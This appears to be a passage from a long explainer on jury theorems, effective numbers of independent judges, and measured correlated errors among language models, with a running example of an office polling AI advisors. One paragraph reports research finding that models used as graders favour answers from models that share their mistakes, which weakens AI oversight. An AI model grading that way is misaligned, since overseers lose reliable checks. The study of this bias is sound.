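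The table averages over votes for and against a breach. If breaches are rare, a vote for a breach is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose there is a breach in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases with a breach and 10% of cases without one. The evidence then points to a breach in 90 of the 100 cases with one and in 90 of the 900 others. A unanimous vote for a breach raises the probability of a breach to only 50%, however many advisors took part. The same vote from nine independent advisors would raise it to 99.6%.

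In a criminal trial, this can make proof beyond reasonable doubt impossible. If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95%, and evidence pointing to guilt raises it only to 90%, no jury vote can justify a conviction. Dietrich and List note that this holds even for a unanimous jury of ten million.

### Shared assumptions and other common causes

Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret any body of evidence correctly. This excludes cases in which the evidence supports the right answer but most jurors misread it in the same way. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) allow for such cases by considering every common cause of the votes.

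In one example, a government asks a group of economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and prevents them from communicating. They may still all be wrong because published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, or because they share a false theoretical assumption, such as that the prices of certain credit default swaps (a form of insurance against default) are only weakly correlated. Even weather that gives them all a headache can make their errors correlated, although it has no bearing on the economy. For language models, overlapping training data is an obvious possible common cause.

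The analysis relies on a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. If two things are correlated and neither influences the other, the correlation is due to common causes, and it disappears once those causes are held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann define a decision problem as the correct answer together with all the common causes of the votes. Their independence premise is that, once the problem is fixed, knowing that one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Causes that affect only one voter, such as a quarrel at home, can still vary.

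This premise is easier to defend than Condorcet's, which is normally true only if the correct answer is the sole common cause of the votes. The new premise allows any number of common causes but requires that no vote influence another, so it would fail if one advisor copied another's answer.

Independence can also fail less obviously, when the votes have no common cause. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates this with two intelligence agents who predict whether two suspects will meet. Each agent watches one suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. Suppose there was no meeting, but the first agent predicted one. The first suspect probably left home, so the second probably did not, and the second agent probably predicted no meeting. The two predictions are therefore correlated given the truth.

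The competence premise has to change too, because a voter who is good on average may be bad at a particular problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. They also assume that, for any distance from one half, competence that far above one half is at least as common across problems as competence that far below it. The office's example meets this condition, because competence is 0.75 on 90% of questions and 0.25 on only 10%. The condition allows for misleading questions, which a requirement of competence on every problem would rule out.

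From these premises they derive a theorem with two conclusions:

- The majority's accuracy increases with the size of the group, apart from a few special cases in which it stays the same.
- It approaches the probability that competence on the problem exceeds one half, plus half the probability that it equals one half. This is the limit that de Finetti's theorem also gives.

Large groups are therefore better than small ones but still fallible. In one of the paper's illustrations, voters' competence takes six values between 0 and 1 and exceeds one half on 65% of problems. A voter is right 57% of the time on average, and even an enormous group would be right only 65% of the time.

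The first conclusion holds because gains and losses on mirror-image problems cancel. In the office's example, enlarging the panel raises its accuracy on a 0.75 question by exactly as much as it lowers its accuracy on a 0.25 question. The losses on the misleading questions, which make up 10% of the total, therefore cancel the gains on an equal number of ordinary questions. The remaining 80% of questions provide the net gain, which is why the formula contains the term 0.8*P*ₙ.

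If the competence condition fails, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. One such voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it almost always gets the second kind of problem wrong. The decline is slow, with nine voters still right about 74% of the time and 1,001 voters about 63%.

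Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) defend the assumption that easy problems outnumber hard ones by pointing out that a voter who was usually wrong could notice this and start reversing every answer. But a majority of easy problems is not enough for the theorem. In pool B of the previous section, 62.5% of questions had a success rate above one half, and large panels were still less accurate than small ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann also warn that larger crowds may do worse if competence on easy and hard problems lies at different distances from one half.

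We can therefore be more confident that large panels are fallible than that they are better than small ones. If voters are equally competent and vote independently on each problem, a large panel is fallible whenever some problems are hard, but whether it improves on a small panel depends on the whole distribution of competence across problems. Some evidence suggests that this distribution is favourable for language models. The one-factor normal model satisfies the competence condition whenever average competence exceeds one half, and it closely matched the error pattern Turkmen and colleagues observed on medical questions.

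In Dietrich and List's model, only better evidence can raise the limit. If some problems are hard because of a shared assumption, correcting that assumption can raise it too. This changes how Dietrich and Spiekermann view discussion before a vote. Condorcet's premises make discussion suspect because it tends to make votes dependent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann treat it as one of the common causes that define the problem, so its value depends on whether it makes voters more competent. Discussion among the economists might turn a hard problem into an easy one if it exposed the mistake about credit default swaps, but it would do the opposite if it persuaded the doubters to accept the mistake.

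### Fixing the question

If the office applies Condorcet's theorem to a single question, with its particular photographs and everything else that influences all the advisors held fixed, the votes are independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, accepts that independence is a reasonable premise in this setting. But the competence premise then concerns the advisors' success rate on that one question, and the office cannot know whether it exceeds one half.

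In the office's example, the rate is either 0.75 or 0.25. If it is 0.25, the votes are independent and the theorem works in reverse, so adding advisors makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of nine is right only 4.9% of the time, and a majority of 21 only 0.6%. The average of 0.7 applies only to a question drawn at random from those the office might ask. The common causes are not fixed for such a question, so the errors are correlated again. If the office learned that one advisor had answered wrongly, the chance that a second was also wrong would rise from 30% to 37.5%. After two wrong answers, the chance that a third advisor was wrong would be 50%.

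Condorcet's two premises, independence and competence, are each defensible in one setting, but the theorem needs both to hold in the same setting. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between the premises in their 2016 working paper *Jury Theorems*.

The office could avoid this problem if it could recognise misleading questions and set them aside. Dietrich objects that, to know whether evidence is misleading, one would usually have to know the correct answer already. If the photographs strongly suggest there is no breach, an observer can expect most advisors to answer no, but can't tell whether their competence on the question is very high or very low. The votes don't help either, because in the office's example a split of any given size is as common on misleading questions as on ordinary ones. Past cases whose answers later became known could show how often the evidence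 misleads, but not whether it is misleading this time.

Fixing the question may also leave little variation for a vote to average out. If voters share all the relevant evidence and respond to it alone, perfectly rationally, each voter's answer is fixed. The votes are then independent in a trivial sense, like those of a model that always answers "no breach", and adding voters does not change the panel's answer.

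Dietrich thinks Condorcet's limit could be plausible if a decision counts as correct when the available information justifies it. Acquitting a guilty defendant is then correct when the evidence of guilt is insufficient. Under this definition, a very large panel could be almost certain to give the office the answer that its photographs justify, even if that answer is "no breach" and the missing missiles are in the tunnels.

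## The effective number of independent judges

Nine advisors who share some of their errors provide less independent judgment than nine who don't, and the office may want a single figure for how much less. The effective number of judges, n_eff, is the number of independent judges, each as competent as the panel's members, whose share of correct votes would vary as much from question to question as the panel's does. For *m* independent judges, the variance of the share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. For the panel it is *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)φ]/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

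$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

Competence cancels out, so n_eff depends only on panel size and error correlation. It equals *n* when φ is 0 and falls to 1 when all members have identical records.

| Panel size | n_eff, φ = 0.1 | n_eff, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 |

The last row follows from turning the formula upside down:

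$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \varphi + \frac{1-\varphi}{n}$$

Adding advisors shrinks only the second term, so for positive φ the effective number can never exceed 1/φ. Panels approach this ceiling with fewer advisors when φ is higher. At φ = 0.4, fourteen advisors reach 90% of it, and adding a tenth advisor to a panel of nine raises n_eff by only 0.03. At φ = 0.1, reaching 90% takes 81 advisors, so adding advisors is still useful in larger panels.

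If φ is negative, n_eff is larger than the number of advisors on the panel. In an earlier example, no two of the three advisors were ever wrong on the same question, and their n_eff is 21.

### Where the formula comes from

The survey statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so we learn less about a city from ten interviews on one block than from ten scattered across it. In his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, Kish introduced the term "design effect" for the variance of a survey's estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of *b* people, the design effect is 1 + (*b* − 1) times the correlation between members of a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect.

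The answers the office gets from its advisors are grouped by question, as interviews in a survey are grouped by block. If nine advisors with an error correlation of 0.4 answer 1,000 questions, their 9,000 answers measure average competence only as precisely as about 2,140 independent answers would.

Kish later extended the formula to surveys that give some answers more weight than others, but he justified the extension on intuitive grounds and warned that his treatment might be incomplete. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) supplied a model in which all observations have the same variance, any two in the same cluster have the same correlation, and observations in different clusters are uncorrelated. Under this model, the formula is exact for a panel whose votes all count equally. If some votes count for more, the formula can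 overstate the design effect and so make n_eff too low.

### Experts who estimate a quantity

Suppose the office asks how many missiles the partner has deployed, and each advisor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 missiles. If the errors are independent, the average of nine estimates has a standard deviation of 3.3 missiles. If each pair of advisors' errors has a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation is 6.8, and adding more advisors would never bring it below 6.3.

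Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker as uncertain as a given set of dependent ones. Their formula for equally correlated experts, which Broomell and Budescu (2009) give in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, has the same form as Kish's, so the office's nine estimators are worth about 2.1 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be remarkably low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising because it implies that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

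If the errors are jointly normal and average out to zero, the office needs only n_eff to work out how dependence affects the average. The average error is then also normal, so its variance determines how often the average misses by any given amount. Two panels with equally precise members and the same n_eff therefore have equally accurate averages. When panels vote instead, equally accurate members and the same n_eff do not guarantee equally accurate results.

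Broomell and Budescu also collect correlations between human experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.60 makes the thirteen forecasters worth 1.6 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.82 means that a panel of any size is worth at most 1.2.

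Converting a correlation into an effective number of experts is safe only when the correlation is between their errors. Experts' estimates can also be correlated because they all track the truth. Suppose the experts' errors are independent and each has a quarter of the variance of the quantity being estimated. Any two experts' estimates then have a correlation of 0.8. The formula would give a ceiling of 1.25 effective experts, although the average of enough estimates would be almost exactly right.

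In 1978 the decision researcher Robin Hogarth published a formula that uses the correlation between experts' estimates rather than between their errors. In it, the correlation between the experts' average and the truth is √n_eff times the correlation between a typical expert's estimates and the truth. In the example, that individual correlation is 0.89, and 0.89 × √1.25 is 1, so an average that reached the ceiling of 1.25 would correlate perfectly with the truth. Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's formula as essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's. The algebra is the same, but an n_eff of 1.25 is bad if it is calculated from errors and may be good if it is calculated from estimates. For the office's yes-or-no questions, φ is always a correlation between records of right and wrong answers.

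### When some pairs are more alike than others

Two models from one developer may share more errors than two models from different developers. Kish's formula is still exact if all the advisors are equally competent and φ is the average over all pairs, because the variance of the vote share depends on the sum of the covariances. If competence differs, the formula is an approximation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also uses a second version, *n*/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This matrix contains the pairwise correlations between members, with ones on the diagonal. If each member's record is rescaled to have a variance of 1, λ_max is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the records can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It is 1 if the records are uncorrelated and *n* if they are identical. If all pairs have the same positive correlation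 φ, λ_max is 1 + (*n* − 1)φ, and the two versions agree.

Suppose three of the office's nine advisors are copies of one model that always give the same answer, while the other six err independently of the copies and of one another. Three of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.083 and Kish's formula gives 5.4. The three copies produce the largest eigenvalue, which is 3, so the eigenvalue version gives 3. Now suppose the panel consists of three independent models with three copies of each. Kish's formula drops to 3, as it should, but the eigenvalue version still gives 3 because the largest eigenvalue hasn't changed.

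The eigenvalue version can therefore be too pessimistic about a panel with one tight cluster, and it never exceeds the figure from Kish's formula. For a simple majority vote, the average correlation is the better choice. The panel with one set of copies also shows that removing members can help. If the office dropped two of the three copies, n_eff would rise from 5.4 to 7.

The two versions gave 2.18 and 2.16 for the panel in *Nine Judges*. Such agreement requires only that each member be about as correlated with the rest of the panel as any other member is. *Nine Judges* treats it as confirmation that the pairs were about equally correlated, which is too strong a conclusion. For example, the versions also agree for a panel made up of three copies each of three models, where some pairs have a correlation of 1 and others 0. The pairwise correlations in *Nine Judges* ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

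### Estimating the correlation

The office needs a set of past questions whose answers it has since learned. It can then make a table with a row for each question and a column for each advisor, and mark each answer right or wrong. For any two advisors, let *a* be the number of questions both got wrong, *b* and *c* the numbers that only the first or only the second got wrong, and *d* the number both got right. Their error correlation is

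$$\varphi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose two advisors each got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 153 that both got wrong. Then *b* and *c* are 147, *d* is 553, and φ is 63,000/210,000, or 0.3. With nine advisors, the office repeats this for all 36 pairs and averages the φ values. If the advisors are equally competent, the office can instead compute n_eff directly by dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the variance of the share of correct votes across questions.

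*Nine Judges* prefers φ to Cohen's kappa, another common measure of agreement, arguing that kappa mixes dependence with error rates. But error rates affect φ too. If one advisor is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 30%, φ cannot exceed 0.51, even if the second advisor is wrong every time the first one is. When advisors' error rates differ widely, a moderate φ therefore doesn't prove that their errors are mostly separate.

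*Nine Judges* used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in n_eff. It drew 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculated n_eff, repeating the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.07 to 2.31. A smaller set of questions would give a wider interval. In the office's earlier example, the evidence misleads on 10% of questions and a panel of nine has a true n_eff of 4.8. An estimate from 1,000 past questions would usually fall between about 4.4 and 5.3, while an estimate from 100 could easily be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.6.

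The bootstrap interval accounts only for chance in which questions of a given kind ended up in the set. It doesn't account for differences between past and future questions, which may matter more. The same nine advisors would have had an n_eff of 9 if the evidence had never been misleading, 6.1 if it had been misleading on 5% of the past questions instead of 10%, and 3.7 if it had been misleading on 20%. An office may be more likely to learn the answer in cases where the evidence was clear from the start, and a record of such cases would make its advisors look more independent than they are.

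### Three panels with the same effective number

As pools A and B showed, panels with the same error correlation can have different patterns of success rates. In each of the following panels, competence is 0.70 and φ is about 0.107, so nine members have an n_eff of about 4.8 and the ceiling is about 9.3:

- In the shared-evidence panel, from the earlier example, each member's probability of being right is 0.75 on 90% of questions and 0.25 on the misleading 10%.
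- In the mixed-difficulty panel, the probability is 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half.
- In the opinion-leader panel, each member copies a leader, who is right 70% of the time, with probability 0.327. The members' success rate is about 0.80 when the leader is right and 0.47 when the leader is wrong.

| Panel size | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, mixed difficulty | Majority right, opinion leader |
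|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.5% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| 9 | 86.1% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 21 | 89.5% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| 101 | 90.0% | 92.2% | 78.4% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 100% | 70% |

With three members, the panels' accuracies are within two percentage points of one another. As the panels grow, their accuracy depends increasingly on the share of misleading questions, which is 10% for the shared-evidence panel, zero for the mixed-difficulty panel and 30% for the opinion-leader panel. The mixed-difficulty panel is the least accurate of the three at nine members and the most accurate at 101.

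Using n_eff as the panel size in Condorcet's formula works tolerably well here for nine members but fails for very large panels. Five independent advisors with a competence of 0.7 would be right 83.7% of the time, and the actual figures for nine members are between 81% and 86%. For very large panels, the ceiling of 9.3 independent judges suggests an accuracy of slightly over 90%, but the true limits range from 70% to 100%. With this competence and correlation, Cantelli's inequality allows an even lower limit of 64%, which would happen if the success rate were just under one half on 36% of questions and about 0.81 on the rest.

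A high n_eff also doesn't mean the advisors are any good. Nine advisors who each toss a coin have an n_eff of 9, and their majority is right half the time. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise, and more noise makes any two experts less correlated. Noise can also make votes less correlated. Suppose nine advisors have a competence of 0.7 and an error correlation (φ) of 0.4, and the office replaces a random 30% of each advisor's answers with coin tosses. Their competence falls to 0.64 and φ falls to 0.18, so n_eff rises from 2.1 to 3.7. If the advisors are interchangeable draws from a large pool, the accuracy that the majority approaches as the panel grows doesn't change, because the noise moves every success rate towards one half without moving any across it. An office that chose its panel for the highest n_eff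 could therefore favour noisier advisors.

### What to report beside it

n_eff measures variance, so it does not by itself give the accuracy of a vote or the rate of shared errors. An office that reports it should also report how accurate the members and the majority were on the same questions, how often all the members were wrong, and how often a unanimous answer was wrong.

| Panel of nine | All nine wrong, per 10,000 questions | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
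|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | 75 | 10% |
| Mixed difficulty | 4 | 0.3% |
| Opinion leader | 10 | 1.0% |

If the office took an n_eff of 4.8 to mean that its panel was as good as five independent advisors, it would expect about 1.4% of unanimous answers to be wrong. The true figure for the shared-evidence panel is seven times higher.

If all members of a panel are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have all given the same answer, but with more than two possible answers their wrong answers can differ. The models in *Nine Judges* had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and right on 290 of these (90.9%), so it was unanimously wrong on 29. On the other 22 of the 51, the models split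 between the two wrong answers. A user who treated disagreement as a warning would therefore have been warned on only 22 of the 51 questions.

These statistics show how far to trust agreement at the panel's present size, but they can't predict how accurate a larger panel would be. Only 1% of the opinion-leader panel's unanimous answers are wrong, yet its accuracy eventually falls to 70% as members are added. When the leader is wrong, nine members usually split fairly evenly, so they are seldom all wrong. A panel of thousands would almost always have a wrong majority on those questions. To detect this, the office would have to look at the whole distribution of correct votes per question and notice how many questions split the panel nearly in half. Even then, it couldn't reliably tell from nine votes on a question whether the success rate was 0.47 or 0.53.

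Estimating the rate of shared errors also takes many questions, because such errors can be rare. In 100 past questions, there is a 47% chance that the members of the shared-evidence panel are never all wrong on the same question. If the office finds no such case in 100 questions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, so the office should report the number of questions along with the rate.

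## How often language models err together, and why

An office's 100 past cases are too few to estimate reliably how often all its advisors are wrong together. Public benchmarks contain thousands of questions with known answers, and researchers have used these benchmarks to compare the mistakes of hundreds of language models.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It compares each pair of models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

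| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine. The most surprising pair was Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

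More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. On HELM, the paper's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas a shared developer adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds seven, and a shared base architecture adds eight. Buying advisors from different companies therefore removes only part of the agreement.

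Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer. Independent errors would also produce far fewer than 160 questions that every model missed. Even if 37 independent models were each right only 20% of the time, they would all miss only about three questions in 12,000.

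Shared wrong answers do the most damage on questions with several options. Suppose each member of a large panel has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, each wrong option gets about 20% of the votes and the correct answer wins. If the wrong answers are all the same, that option wins with 60%. On the office's yes-or-no questions, two wrong advisors always agree, so Kim and colleagues' rate would be 100% for any pair. The office instead needs to know how often its advisors are wrong on the same questions.

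Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for a simulation of hiring. They measured each model's errors as differences from a human's ratings, and the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. This may be too high, because any mistake by the human rater shifts both models' measured errors in the same direction. A wrong answer key has a similar effect on a benchmark, since models that give the true answer are all marked wrong.

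### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers both missing the same questions and choosing the same wrong answers. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance, averaged over questions, that two models would agree if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two independent models with the same average accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent ones would, and positive when they agree more often.

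If two of the office's advisors agree on 70.5% of questions, instead of the 58% expected under independence, their CAPA is (70.5 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 0.30. For equally competent advisors who give definite answers to yes-or-no questions, CAPA equals the error correlation φ.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the larger benchmark. Another measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

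Shared errors also weaken one model's ability to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers without seeing the correct ones. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and some of this preference remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

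### Answers to open-ended questions

If the office asks its advisors to list ways the partner might hide missiles, there is no single correct answer, but advisors who all suggest tunnels are less useful than advisors who suggest different methods. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that models give similar answers even to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

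Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 responses from the original project, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

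Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues used software that scores how similar two texts are, with 1 for the closest match, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same prompt seem similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these already exceeded the original paper's threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is still unclear whether models are more uniform than human writers.

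### How much of the agreement is difficulty

Any claim that models agree too much relies on a null model, the assumed pattern of answers from independent models. Kim's and Goel's null models ignore that some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this omission could account for much of the excess agreement. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) Monoculture, or algorithmic monoculture, means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike.

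Suppose half of the office's questions are easy and half are hard. Each advisor is right 95% of the time on the easy questions and 45% of the time on the hard ones, and the advisors answer any given question independently. Their average competence is 0.7. Two of them agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall, which is the rate that gave a CAPA of 0.30 above. A null model based on accuracy alone predicts 58% agreement, so the rest counts as excess. A null model that includes difficulty predicts 70.5%, leaving no excess.

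To apply this idea to real models, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly as

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ sets how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ sets how strongly success depends on ability. After estimating these numbers, they subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 or 0, and calculated how the remainders correlated between models. They used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Adding difficulty removed much of the excess correlation, and for some pairs it turned a strongly positive figure into a slightly negative one.

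This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlations looked like noise, although these models probably share designs and training methods. As they added models from other developers, the correlations among OpenAI's models rose. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Once the sample includes models that answer those questions correctly, the questions look less hard overall, and the shared errors show up as correlation.

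The average remaining correlation is close to zero partly because of the estimation method, which chooses each question's difficulty so that the models' remainders roughly cancel on that question. This happens whatever the models are like, so the informative result is the pattern around the average, such as a group of models whose remainders are still positively correlated.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough hidden properties of the questions can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers. Similarly, by de Finetti's theorem, the votes of exchangeable voters are always independent once the success rate *Q* is fixed. The data alone therefore can't settle whether models agree too much. Researchers have to decide which reasons for agreement the null model should account for. Jo and colleagues advise them to justify that choice and test whether their conclusion holds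 under several reasonable null models.

Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they allowed for a second kind of ability, they found two clusters of models, which matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects they were good at. They could not tell whether the HELM models share blind spots or the same questions are just hard for all of them, because those models are too alike.

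### What difficulty means for a vote

The dispute matters less for the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example with easy and hard questions, there is no excess agreement under the null model with difficulty, yet a majority of nine advisors is right only 69% of the time, compared with 90% if each had a 70% chance of being right on every question. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because the success rates on the hard questions are below one half. Those rates and φ, which is 0.30, are the same whatever we call the cause.

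An advisor who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can guess and be right half the time. A success rate below one half, such as 45%, therefore means that something draws the advisors towards the wrong answer. In item response theory, questions that leave advisors guessing and questions that draw them towards the wrong answer both count as difficult, but only the second kind is misleading in the sense used here.

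What the office should do depends on the cause. If the photographs would mislead any analyst, replacing the models won't help and the office needs better evidence. If the questions are hard only for this family of models, adding a different kind of advisor could help. The office could test this by giving past questions to an outside analyst who doesn't know the panel's answers. If the analyst is usually right where the panel was wrong, the problem is with the panel. If the analyst makes the same mistakes, the problem is more likely with the evidence, although the analyst may share an assumption with the models.

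### Measurements on newer models

Most of the models Kim and Goel compared date from 2024 or earlier. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, counting only the combinations of answers in which at least one model was wrong.

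The null model accounts for tempting wrong options. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide by chance. On a scale where 0 is that rate and 1 is the maximum, the average pair scored about 0.14. Newer models therefore share wrong answers more often than the appeal of those answers would predict. But the calculation assumes that two models miss questions independently, so question difficulty could still explain some of the excess.

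Tieman and Markou also asked whether the models' ordinary writing could show which pairs fail together. Similarity of meaning, which Jiang and colleagues studied, had no clear relation to shared failure once they adjusted for accuracy. A measure based on file compression did better. A compressor shortens a file by using patterns in it, so if one model's text helps it shorten another's, the two texts share patterns. After adjustment for how often each character appears, the excess of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Advisors that phrase things differently may therefore still make the same mistakes, but less obvious patterns in their writing may give some warning. The relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more accurate.

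### Why models share errors

The best evidence about why models err together comes from experiments that change one thing and check whether the errors change too. Such experiments give some support to preference training, a common prompt, and training on other models' outputs as causes. The evidence for shared components, rising capability, and overlapping training text comes mainly from comparing existing models, which usually differ in many ways at once.

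**Preference training** has the strongest experimental support as a cause of shared errors, though only among copies of one model. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. In preference training, they next show it pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one that people or other models preferred. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied a common version, Direct Preference Optimization, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

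In a prediction market, participants buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Begin and colleagues ran such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% that one copy got alone, and increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not clearly help.

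They then compared published models from before and after preference training, again using copies of each.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton model, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

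The Princeton comparison shows the largest rise but is the hardest to interpret, because that model was barely better than guessing before the change. The Tulu results are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together more often. A further stage of training, which rewarded the smaller Tulu model for answers that a program could check, made little difference.

The correlation between copies measures how consistently one model answers each question, so these comparisons do not show that preference training makes models from different developers share more errors. If a model used to give the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and now gives it every time, its copies become more correlated, but the majority of a large panel of copies was already wrong. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies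 and 0.40 between models from different families, but they did not measure how preference training changed the correlation between families.

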